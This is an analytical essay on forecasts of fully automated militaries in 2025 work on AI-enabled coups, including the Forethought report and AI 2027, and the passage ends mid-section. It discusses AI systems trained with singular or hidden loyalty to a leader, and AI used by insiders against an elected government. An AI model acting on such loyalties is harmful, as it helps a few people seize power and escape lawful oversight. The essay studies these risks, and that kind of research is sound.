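# When analyses of AI-enabled coups expect fully automated militaries to exist

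## Why soldiers are a check on coups, and what full automation would change

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by one person or a small group that relies on advanced artificial intelligence. The term does not cover AI systems that turn on humanity on their own. Such a coup could be a military coup, in which officers use their command of troops to remove a government abruptly and illegally. It could also be an executive coup, in which a sitting head of state overturns the legal order from within, usually at the end of a long period of backsliding, when an elected leader gradually removes checks on power. An example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the 1970s and by most accounts an authoritarian state by 2020.

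Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that advanced AI could make coups possible even in established democracies. Part of their argument is that anyone who wanted to take or keep control of a state by force has always needed other people to carry the weapons. They argued that a fully automated military, in which AI and robots can replace all human personnel from infantry to commanders, would end that need.

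No fully automated military exists. Analysts disagree about how soon one could exist, and the disagreement matters only if soldiers hinder coups.

### Why a coup needs other people

Half of all coups fail. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to find out why, using 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and some 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, a game-theory term for a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as he puts it in a line quoted in a Good Authority review. Earlier writers had treated a coup either as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a kind of violent election, which the more popular side wins, but Singh found that neither description fitted.

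An officer who hears that a coup is under way doesn't know what the other garrisons will do. If he backs the losing side, he may lose his career or his life, and if both sides fight, his soldiers will be killing their own countrymen. So he tries to guess which side most of his colleagues will take, and joins it. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to the historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017).

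In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk, Davidson illustrated how this lets a minority win: a tenth of an army can prevail even if two-thirds of it prefers the existing government, provided the two-thirds do not know that they are the majority. The plotters need active help from a few and inaction from everyone else. Their fear that the others will resist can be enough to stop a coup. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had more force than their opponents. They cancelled the attack on the parliament building because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

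Orbach thinks Singh's theory is useful but overstated. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and the data begin only in 1950. In the older cases Orbach has studied, soldiers' convictions mattered a good deal. Both the German officers who plotted against Hitler in July 1944 and their opponents assumed that ordinary soldiers would follow only Hitler while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some senior generals sympathised with a revolt by junior officers until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered them to suppress it. Civilians mattered in Turkey in 2016, when crowds and the opposition parties helped defeat plotters who had already announced their victory.

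Orbach's correction matters for democracies. Davidson says American troops strongly oppose breaking the law and expect one another to oppose it too. On a strict reading of Singh, only that expectation would protect the country, and a sudden change in expectations could remove the protection. If Orbach is right, the troops' own opposition to breaking the law also protects the country.

Soldiers are an uneven check on coups, since they carry them out as well as prevent them. Singh counts at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000 in 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67 percent in Latin America and half in Asia. Coups are very rare in mature democracies, where the check is strongest, so removing it would change the most in those countries.

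### Why a ruler must share power

Milan Svolik notes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone, so they rule with allies such as party figures, traditional elites and the generals in charge of repression. To stay in power, a dictator has to keep down the population, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian control, and keep his allies from replacing him, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian power-sharing.

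The army can fail a ruler on the first count. When protests spread across Romania in December 1989, the army at some point refused to go on using force against the population, and within three days Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest. He was dead soon after. But most dictators fall to people much closer to them. Svolik looked at 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of exit is clear. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Regime insiders removed 205. (He counts all of these as coups, whether or not soldiers led them, so the number measures dependence on allies in general and not on troops alone.)

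Soldiers protect a ruler from uprisings but make a coup more likely. An army that can crush an uprising can also depose him, and once he depends on it to survive, it can demand money, autonomy or a say in policy. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia kept his army small and underequipped for this reason. Not every ruler can do that. In *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (2020), a dictator who faces an organised mass opposition has to enlarge the army, and the elites who come in with it are a new coup threat.

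The same threat also constrains rulers who stay in office. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) argues that a dictator can share power through a party or a legislature only when his allies could credibly threaten to rebel.

Dependence on people does not always restrain a ruler. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Fidel Castro each gathered so much power that no ally could credibly threaten them, and they did it with human armies. Svolik argues that such rulers won a series of contests with their allies, any of which they might have lost, and he expects this outcome to be rare. Even after winning, Stalin needed officers and policemen to keep obeying him. A ruler with an automated army could reach the same position without winning those contests or relying on human officers and policemen.

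### The argument, step by step

The case that automation would remove the check has five steps:

1. To seize a state, or to hold it against opposition, a leader needs armed force, and until now armed force has meant a great many people.
2. Those people can refuse, stand aside or change sides, and a leader who expects this will often not give the order.
3. Engineers could build machines that do everything soldiers do and that do not refuse.
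4. A leader who controls enough of these machines does not need the soldiers.
5. So the check described in step 2 no longer binds that leader.

History supports the first two steps, with the exceptions just described. Analysts dispute how much is "enough" in step 4, since a few battalions have sometimes sufficed. Step 3 is the premise about technology, so the question of timing depends on it.

Full automation would remove this check if machines could do everything soldiers do and would not refuse orders. The first condition depends on progress in AI and robotics, and one can try to predict when it will be met. The second depends on what the machines' makers and owners decide. In the military case, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about a decision to build in singular loyalty, an AI system's open obedience to one leader above law and institutions. They do not expect this by default,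 and they expect pressure to make military systems follow the law. But they fear that designers will train a system to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson adds that existing American law might well permit robots that simply follow the commander in chief, because legislators have never had to consider the possibility.

Designers could also build military systems that refuse unlawful orders and report suspicious ones to several authorities. If these safeguards worked reliably, an automated army would be a stronger check on coups than human officers who wait to see which side their colleagues join. Predicting when fully automated militaries will be possible is therefore not enough to predict when they would make coups easier.

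The argument is also stronger for taking power than for keeping it. One military government in Ghana handed power back because it had become very unpopular and the country could not function without the cooperation of people outside the army. Robot soldiers alone would not have solved that problem. A ruler who wanted to ignore strikes and civil disobedience would also need machines to replace workers and officials, which the Forethought report envisages too.

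### Earlier versions

These concerns predate 2025. In a November 2012 essay, Human Rights Watch (2012) listed leaders who failed to seize or keep power because their troops would not fire on the people: the Soviet plotters of 1991, Slobodan Milosevic, Hosni Mubarak and Ben Ali. It then asked readers to imagine Bashar al-Assad in command of autonomous drones, "an army that will never refuse an order, no matter how immoral". Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), first circulated in 2014, was concerned with corporate rather than military power. He imagined a corporation whose AI models society in enough detail to work out how to promote public policies that favour the company. He thought it difficult to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 2029. People also discussed the danger from armed machines on online forums, in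 debates such as *Near-Term Risk*, whose full title called killer robots a threat to freedom and democracy. In one forum discussion before 2025, a commenter imagined the United States automating branches of its military over about ten years to keep up with other countries, while AGI contributed to robotics research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most work; definitions differ on whether physical work counts.) The commenter thought a coup unlikely in any particular country, but worried that one or two countries might have one over roughly fifteen years.

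### Machines that assist soldiers and machines that replace them

Armies already use a good deal of AI, and AI-controlled drones have become more important in the last few years, but this does not mean that the human check is gradually disappearing. Davidson argued in July 2025 that a leader must still rely on people to work with AI that augments them, but need not rely on anyone once AI and robots can fully replace them. He called this change a "phase shift" on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, whose transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

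Suppose that one operator with good software can do the work of fifty soldiers. The leader now has far fewer people to persuade, which is already a change for the worse, but the operator can still refuse, and so can the crew who arm and repair the machines. The leader stops needing their cooperation only when software and robots take over all of these jobs.

Commanders can check a coup as much as infantry can. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez explained that armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions mainly because of the limits of human cognition, since no one can direct 10,000 soldiers individually. Officers at each layer can also hold up an illegal order. AI that could coordinate thousands of units directly would make these layers unnecessary, while an army of robots under a full hierarchy of human officers would still have them. Davidson's version of full replacement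 includes commanders and strategists as well as soldiers on the ground.

The shift may be sharp for any single job, but a whole army would more likely go through it piecemeal and be partly automated for some time. During that time, some units could fight without human soldiers, and the check on coups would remain intact only in the units that still depended on soldiers.

### Three dates

A claim about when armies will be automated may refer to when the technology could replace soldiers, when some military has actually deployed it, or when enough of it is in service to matter for a coup. These dates may be years apart. Research in AI and robotics determines when the technology is ready. Budgets, laws, factory capacity and cautious generals can delay deployment, while fear that a rival will move first can speed it up. How much automation is enough for a coup depends on which units have been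 automated and what the remaining soldiers would do.

Forecasts of when a technology will exist, when militaries will deploy it, and when it could enable a coup are easy to confuse when quoted. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) cited experts who thought that weapons able to select and engage targets without human intervention could arrive within 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. That forecast is about a technology, and a much more modest one than a robot that can do everything an infantryman does. The forum commenter's ten years were a guess about deployment, and the fifteen years were a guess about coups.

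The last two dates may not come in the expected order, either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about systems that are both fully autonomous and widely deployed, but they do not think the entire military must be automated before the risk of a coup becomes serious. That could happen while most military personnel are still human.

Their own forecast gives a rough date for an earlier event, the arrival of expert-surpassing AI, meaning AI better than top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including physical work. It gives no separate date for an army that uses such AI. Before that comes the automation of AI research, the point at which AI systems do the work of the researchers who improve AI. Davidson thinks this could set off a software intelligence explosion, rapid progress driven by AI improving its own software without more computer chips, and that military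 technology might then advance much faster than recent trends suggest. How much faster determines the delay between the automation of AI research and a fully automated military. Two forecasters can agree on the year AI research is automated and still disagree widely about the army, if one expects robots to follow within a few years and the other expects factories and procurement offices to keep their usual pace.

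## What the Forethought report dates, and what it leaves undated

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published the Forethought report on 15 April 2025. Its main statement about timing is a single sentence in the introduction. There they acknowledge "broad disagreement" about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, but add that many researchers and industry leaders think this will plausibly happen "within the next 5 or 10 years", which is by 2030 or 2035 if counted from publication. They give no year for a fully automated military, or for robots good enough to staff one.

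It is easy to come away thinking that they did, because of how they define the AI in question.

### A date that comes with the definition

The domains in which expert-surpassing AI has to beat people include weapons development, the control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar then add that such systems could do physical work too, "like controlling robots that can fully replace human soldiers and manual labourers". With that clause in the definition, a date for the military seems to follow:

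1. Expert-surpassing AI can, by definition, run robots that fully replace soldiers.
2. Many researchers and industry leaders think expert-surpassing AI is plausible within 5 or 10 years.
3. So many researchers and industry leaders think robots that fully replace soldiers are plausible within 5 or 10 years.

The conclusion holds only if the people in step 2 were predicting the AI described in step 1. Judging by the forecasts the Forethought report cites, most of them were not. Those forecasts are about "superintelligence", "AGI" or "human-level AI", and Forethought added the clause about soldiers itself. Adding that clause changes what the term covers but provides no new evidence about when engineers will build a robot hand that can clear a jammed rifle in the rain.

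The clause also leaves unclear whether the 5 or 10 years covers hardware. AI that can control a robot soldier could be ready years before anyone manufactures the robot. Most of the domains in the list are desk work, so one could read the 5 or 10 years as a forecast for the software alone, with the machines following at some unstated later time. One could also read it as covering both. On the first reading, the automated military has no date, even if every forecast behind the sentence turns out to be right.

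Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted to persuade governments and AI companies to prepare, and for that they only needed to show a serious possibility. But someone who wants to know how long human soldiers will remain a check on coups needs the date the Forethought report leaves out.

### What each hedge qualifies

The Forethought report includes many caveats about timing, but they apply to events other than the arrival of fully automated militaries. The "broad disagreement" it mentions is about whether and when AI will surpass human experts.

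The report also says that "significant technological progress is needed" to make robots that could match humans at all tasks, then turns straight to price. Benjamin Todd roughly estimated in 2025 that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and suggested that mass production could bring this below $1. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar conclude that automated physical labour would probably cost less than human labour. That may well be true once capable robots exist, but a low price doesn't show that a robot can do an infantryman's job.

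The Forethought report says that full automation "won't happen overnight", although it expects significant automation even in the most important institutions. It says that militaries will be naturally cautious but that competition will probably push them to automate anyway. It gives no rate or number of years for any of this, so "won't happen overnight" could mean three years or thirty. A footnote says that rollout is expected to be gradual, but that even a slow rollout would not be very reassuring, because the mere ability to replace all human workers would have transformative effects.

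The report's last hedge is that AI this advanced is "sufficiently probable" to make its implications worth exploring, especially as some of them are so worrying and so little studied. This is a deliberately low standard. A one-in-ten chance by 2035 would easily meet it, so the fact that they wrote the report shows very little about whether they think an automated army is likely within a decade.

The Forethought report also gives no year for its precautions deadline. It calls for safeguards to be in place by the time AI can "meaningfully assist with coups", and says work on them has to start now because the capabilities could arrive quickly. But AI might give meaningful help with hacking or political strategy before there are any robot soldiers, so even a year for this deadline would not show when to expect a fully automated military.

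The report discusses in only one passage, in any depth, how close together these events might be. It suggests that once AI can automate research on AI software and hardware, progress may speed up so much that all the capabilities in the definition appear "around the same time". If physical abilities did follow cognitive ones that closely, bundling them into one definition would do little harm. Davidson also gives a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after the full automation of AI research, better software alone yields about three years' worth of progress at recent rates. But that estimate is about AI capabilities, and the report contains no comparable one for robots, factories or armies.

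### The two uses of 2030

The year 2030 comes up twice in ways that could pass for a forecast of the automated military. One is a calculation about computer chips. The Forethought report estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system that is as efficient as the human brain. The research group Epoch AI expects the largest company to have computing power of around 10²³ floating-point operations per second by then. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Dividing the first figure by each of the others gives the range:

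- 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶, or one million copies
- 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion copies

This is a prediction about the supply of chips. It assumes that AI will have matched the brain's efficiency by 2030, then works out how many copies the chips could run. It doesn't cover the machines those copies would need to control. Ten billion copies could do a lot of weapons research, but without such machines they could not guard a building. The report's other dated predictions are about money: a training run that costs over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and computing clusters that could cost over a trillion by 2030.

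The report's other mention of 2030 is in a fictional scenario, set in a box and labelled as illustrative. The US government launches "Project Prometheus" that year and brings the development of the most advanced AI under a single authority. The head of the project replaces its human researchers with AI systems, the project approaches superintelligence, and the armed forces are "soon" using machines that the project's AI helped to design. By the end there are combat robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the scenario to show how three risk factors could combine, and they don't assign it a probability.

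In the scenario, the project starts in 2030. The self-improving AI, the near-superintelligence and the military robots all come later, after unspecified intervals. Even read as a forecast, then, the scenario gives no date for the robot army.

The report gives no year for any of its other scenarios. In one, officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. In another, a company automates its own AI research and then, rapidly, "other cognitive and then physical tasks". This is the report's clearest sign that robots would come after the automation of research, but it doesn't say how long after.

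### The forecasts from industry

The sentence about 5 or 10 years rests on a footnote. Four of the forecasts in it come from well-known figures in the industry:

- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and four thousand is 2035.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought in 2024 that AGI was possible by 2026 or 2027.
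- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 10 years.
- Yann LeCun, then a vice president at Meta, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade.

Most of these dates fall between 2026 and 2035, so they support the wording of the sentence fairly well. All four men worked for companies that build AI, which let them see the technology early and gave them a reason to promote it.

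The larger difficulty in applying these forecasts to soldiering is that none of them mentions robots that match people. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the AI he expects as a system that has no body but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Such a system would be only as good at physical work as the robots available to it. Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 is therefore a date for software. That period has already begun, and everything he expects could happen by the end of it without any army being able to replace its infantry.

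### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

The same footnote cites a survey with very different forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when they expected various milestones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar report a median of "2047 to 2116 for AGI", depending on the definition. They add that the answers varied widely and that some respondents gave median dates within ten years.

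The two years come from different questions. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047. They also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. That combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116. For both questions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

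The two answers seem inconsistent. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues noticed the gap and did not know its cause, but thought it might be a framing effect, a difference produced by the wording of the questions. One possible cause is that the occupations question followed others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may find it harder to believe that the last human job will go soon. "Every task" is more abstract and may make people think of a single very capable machine.

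The combined forecast reached 10 percent in 2027 on the tasks question and in 2037 on the occupations question. That ten-year gap widens to 69 years at the 50 percent mark. So the two framings differ less over how soon full automation might come than over how long the hardest cases could take.

The difference between the two questions affects whether an automated military seems plausible by 2035. On the tasks question, the chance of success by then is between 10 and 50 percent, which most people would call plausible. On the occupations question, it is below 10 percent. Forethought's definition includes manual labour and soldiering, so the lower figure can't be ignored. But the survey is weak evidence either way, because between the 2022 and 2023 editions the date for tasks became 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier.

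Both questions also ask for more than a military needs. An army might be able to do without people while machines were still poor at nursing or repairing old houses. If every occupation is automatable by 2116, then soldiering is automatable by that year at the latest, and perhaps decades before. The same goes for 2047 and the tasks question. For anyone who accepts the forecasts, these years are closer to upper limits on the date for soldiers than to estimates of it. (They are limits on feasibility only, not on deployment.)

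The occupations question is the closer match in form, since in a fully automated military machines have taken over a list of occupations, from cook and mechanic to general. But "better and more cheaply" is an odd standard for soldiers. A ruler who doubts that his troops will obey might pay more for a robot that fights worse, and a cautious defence ministry might keep people in posts that machines could fill for less. Respondents were also supposed to ignore any part of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror. Two careful respondents could disagree about whether an officer's legal responsibility for the use of force counts as such a part, and their dates for a fully automated military might differ by decades as a result.

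The survey has an advantage over many forecasts of AGI because both of its questions, taken literally, include physical work, which a definition of AGI can leave out. A definition limited to mainly non-physical occupations would cover much of the work of a military headquarters, including planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and perhaps a good deal of command. It would not cover the work of an infantryman or a combat engineer, so a date for AGI in that sense would at most help to date the automation of staff officers. It is unclear how literally the respondents took the survey's wording. If most of them had software in mind when they answered the tasks question, 2047 has the same limitation as the industry leaders' dates.

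### What Davidson said in interviews

Davidson answered questions about the argument several times in 2025, and his answers show more clearly how firmly he holds its dates. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI would surpass the top humans in the domains relevant for gaining political power "at some point, maybe in the next few years". He thought AI might be able to replace the technical staff of the leading AI companies very soon.

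He expected the vast majority of military power to end up in fully automated systems "in the fullness of time". Once the technology is good enough, he argued, human soldiers will be slower and less effective than the alternatives, so it will make sense to replace people at every step of the chain. But he called the speed of the process "a big question" and said it would depend on whether countries proceeded cautiously or rushed because of competition with, say, China.

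Davidson came closer to estimating the delay when he explained to 80,000 Hours why checks on AI companies need to start early. He said a hidden loyalty could enter an AI system when a company first develops superhuman AI, "long before military automation actually occurs", and might reach military systems only years later. He was describing a possibility and did not predict how long the delay would be. Still, the remark shows that he does not expect superhuman AI and the automated military to arrive together, although a quick reading of the report's definition would suggest that they do.

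His time frame also varies with the question. On AXRP he said the world would "very plausibly" make the transition to superintelligent AI "over the coming decades", which sounds much slower than "the next few years". The two statements are compatible, since AI could beat experts at persuasion or hacking well before it transformed the world. The July 2025 Future of Life Institute episode includes his risk estimates for the next 5 years and the next 30, so he evidently takes both periods seriously.

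He does not expect the abilities in the report's definition to arrive all at once either. On AXRP he said that strategic planning would probably come somewhat later than coding and mathematics. A computer can check a program or a proof automatically, which gives an AI system a clear signal to learn from. A political strategy plays out slowly in a complicated society, and it is much harder to tell which decisions made it work. Physical skills could lag for other reasons. "Expert-surpassing AI" may therefore arrive only at the end of a long process, and a forecast for the first of these abilities would then be a poor guide to when the last arrives.

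Davidson also said on AXRP that machines will not literally replace soldiers one for one, and that this picture was "just a simplification" to convey how far-reaching the change could be. He expects hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment and to interact in complicated ways. This makes full automation harder to date, since there may never be a single machine whose arrival marks it. Some of the equipment might not need a humanoid robot and could come early. Other jobs, such as searching a building or repairing a vehicle under fire, might still need human soldiers long after most of the force had changed.

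## How other analyses of 2025 date the automated military

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimated when the AI would arrive but not when a fully automated military would exist. Several other works of 2025 also connect automated force with concentrated power, and most treat timing in much the same way. Their treatment of timing depended largely on what each work was meant to prove.

### A decade with no fixed start

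In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn of "loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies". Like Svolik, they start from dictators' dependence on supporters, which would end if obedient machines served as the army and police. They also think automated forces could make coups more likely, whether by people already in office or by people at the companies that build the machines.

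MacAskill and Moorhouse put no year on either danger. They do describe a period in which such things could become possible, "a century in a decade", when about a hundred years of scientific and technological progress at recent rates would happen in ten years or fewer. According to a footnote, this period begins soon after AI research effort reaches parity with human research effort, not in 2025. Parity means that AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires. Even then, a few years might pass before the extra effort produced new technology. They think parity is likely within two decades and could arrive in a matter of years.

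By rough arithmetic, the decade would run from 2030 to 2040 if parity came in 2030 and technology sped up at once. If parity came in 2045, at the end of their two decades, and the lag were three years, it would run from 2048 to 2058. A loyal automated army could therefore appear at any time from 2030 to 2058, or later, since they call parity by 2045 likely but not certain.

It is also unclear when in the decade the army would appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the speed-up with a standard model from the economics of growth:

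growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below one because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The formula divides by a power of A because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. For technology to advance ten times as fast for ten years, S has to grow at least 600-fold, or roughly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for delays from physical experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after parity, still far more than enough.

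But A stands for technology in general, and the model has no separate term for robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century's worth of progress could happen even if medicine made none, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science made enough. By the same logic, it could happen while robots were still too clumsy to replace an infantryman. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect this, and they list robotics among the fields in which simulations can often replace physical experiments. But one could accept everything they say about the compressed decade and still doubt that an army would be automated by the end of it.

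They define AGI by its performance on non-physical tasks and argue separately that capable robots would follow, whereas the Forethought report includes control of robot soldiers in its definition of what its AI can do. They describe current general-purpose robots as about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person" and see two main barriers to better ones, control and cost. They regard control as an AI software problem, so they expect rapid AI progress to solve it. Cost should fall with mass production. When they wrote, manufacturers made perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production rose to a billion a year, and costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, as they have for solar panels, a robot would become about 97.5 percent cheaper.

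MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this growth to start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots. Once robots were building factories that made more robots, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. A ruler who wanted a robot army early in the decade would therefore be trying to build it while growth was still slow.

### How much automation the arguments need

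*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives no date of its own for automated forces, and its argument doesn't depend on one. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or anyone plotting to take over.

This process includes the police, the intelligence services and the armed forces. Kulveit and colleagues point to two restraints on how a government uses them. Their members may refuse an order, and the government can't safely do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Replacing the members with AI weakens both restraints. Governments would have ordinary reasons to do it, such as keeping up with rival states and saving money. They might also like that AI systems, if they stay under control, don't build up independent power bases as officials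 and generals do.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives mainly on revenue from a source such as oil and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such a state has less need to listen to its citizens, but that need doesn't end in any particular year. If automated forces work the same way, a date for full automation is of limited interest, since the damage begins long before it.

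This differs from Davidson's view that full replacement would be a phase shift. If a government replaced half its riot police with machines, Davidson would point out that it still relied on the other half, who could refuse to act. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that the government would already have less reason to care what the police and their families think. Both could be right, because Davidson asks whether a leader could act without anyone's consent, while Kulveit and colleagues ask how much that consent matters to the leader.

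Nobody in their account has to seize power, so it does not strictly describe an AI-enabled coup. It still matters for coups, because a state whose soldiers and citizens have lost most of their leverage would be easier to seize. They recommend tracking how large a role AI plays in security forces, among other measures of human influence. One of the open research questions they list is at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised. If armies have such a threshold, someone will need to estimate when it will be reached.

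*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also describes a threat that requires less than full automation. The report is about internal deployment, where a company uses an AI system itself without offering it to anyone else. Stix and colleagues worry that a few people inside a company could have sole access to a system far better than anything the public or the government knows about, and could turn it against an elected government.

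This would require AI that is better than top human experts at strategically valuable tasks such as political persuasion, cyber operations and military command. Stix and colleagues think the danger would be especially serious if the state had also integrated AI deeply into its armed forces. Deep integration requires much less than replacing every soldier. An army could use AI for planning, logistics and communications while people still carried all the rifles. Those people could still refuse to take part, and Stix and colleagues don't estimate how deeply AI would have to be integrated before their refusal stopped mattering.

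MacAskill and Moorhouse use both standards. A dictator who wants to rule without any supporters needs machines for all the key functions of the state, including the work of officials as well as soldiers, which is close to full automation. But they also say that loyal machines would let a leader rely on "a much smaller coalition of supporters", which could happen with a partly automated military.

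### Where the year 2030 comes from

Stix and colleagues give a date for advanced AI rather than for an automated military. Their summary says that AI systems could match or surpass human intelligence by 2030, "according to these companies and independent experts". The company forecasts they cite fit this well: 2026 or 2027 for Anthropic, before 2029 for OpenAI, 2029 for the chipmaker Nvidia and 2030 for Google DeepMind. For independent experts, they cite the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and give a range of 2028 to 2043. Since 2030 is near the early end of that range, most of the support for it comes from the companies.

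Like the industry forecasts behind the Forethought report, Google DeepMind's forecast is explicitly about "most cognitive tasks", so it gives no date for robots.

The 2025 analyses share many of their forecasts. Forecasts by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in the Forethought report's footnote, in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and in the opening lines of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' scenario *AI 2027* (2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* also cites *AI 2027* on when very capable AI might arrive, and the Forethought report on how a coup might come about. MacAskill has written papers on the intelligence explosion with Davidson and Hadshar. The works from 2025 that point to about 2030 are therefore not independent estimates.

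MacAskill and Moorhouse cite one forecast that does involve robots. Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when someone will announce the first general AI system, which must pass robotics tests as well as cognitive ones to qualify. In February 2025 their combined estimate was mid-2030. By July 2026 it had moved more than two years later, to October 2032, according to Metaculus's own list of questions. A system that passed the tests would still be far from able to staff an army.

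*Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in its survey of related work, but does not adopt his numbers. Critch put a 50 percent chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to human extinction, and placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. He expected the most likely route to be the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. Such an economy could presumably equip an army without people too, but Critch was dating the loss of control and did not say when such an army would exist.

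### A scenario with a calendar

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, twelve days before the Forethought report. It is a detailed story about the next few years of AI, with dates for the events. They wrote that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and that it was "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the 2020s.

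The early dates in the story concern AI research, and Stix and colleagues quote several of them. By early 2026, progress in AI algorithms could be 50 percent faster than without AI's help. By early 2027, automated researchers could be almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering, but their "research taste", or judgment about what is worth trying, would only match that of a scientist at the 25th percentile. By June 2027, there could be what Dario Amodei has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

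Humanoid robots come later in the story and depend on this progress. If automated research arrives three years late, the robots will probably be late too, unless robotics advances quickly enough without it. The dates for the robots are therefore uncertain both because the research dates are uncertain and because progress in robotics is hard to predict.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say in a footnote that the scenario depicts "something like our mode", and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later, though readers often take the scenario as a statement of when they expected these things to happen. The mode is the single most likely outcome, and the median is the date by which they think there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will have arrived. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in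 2029, 10 percent in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 percent. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because the arrival date can't be earlier than today but could be decades away.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time of the footnote, the group as a whole thought of it as closer to a mode, with their medians later.

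In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant believed that, with one possible exception, nobody associated with the scenario expected events to move as fast as it depicted. Another, whose median estimate for AGI's arrival was the second half of 2028, agreed that events would probably move more slowly but said the scenario's progression was close to the timeline they considered most likely.

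Even a modal scenario, the single most likely path, is unlikely to come true in full. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of happening on time given that the earlier steps did, the chance that all five happen on time is about 17 percent (0.7^5). A robot army near the end of such a scenario could therefore be unlikely to exist by the date given.

The forecasters' track records are a reason to take their dates seriously, though more so for software than for robots. Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario in 2021. He and his colleagues say it got many things wrong, but in it he correctly predicted AI that reasons in written steps, models that use more computing power when they answer, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. These predictions are about software, policy or money, so they don't show how well he can judge how fast anyone can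 build machines that move around in the physical world.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one participant also objected that the scenario made too much of humanoid robots, since the world already has billions of "human-shaped things". This is a reasonable point about the economy, since a very capable AI could direct human workers long before it had robots to replace them. It applies less well to coups, where a leader would want robots precisely because people can refuse orders.

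### Why only the scenario needs a calendar
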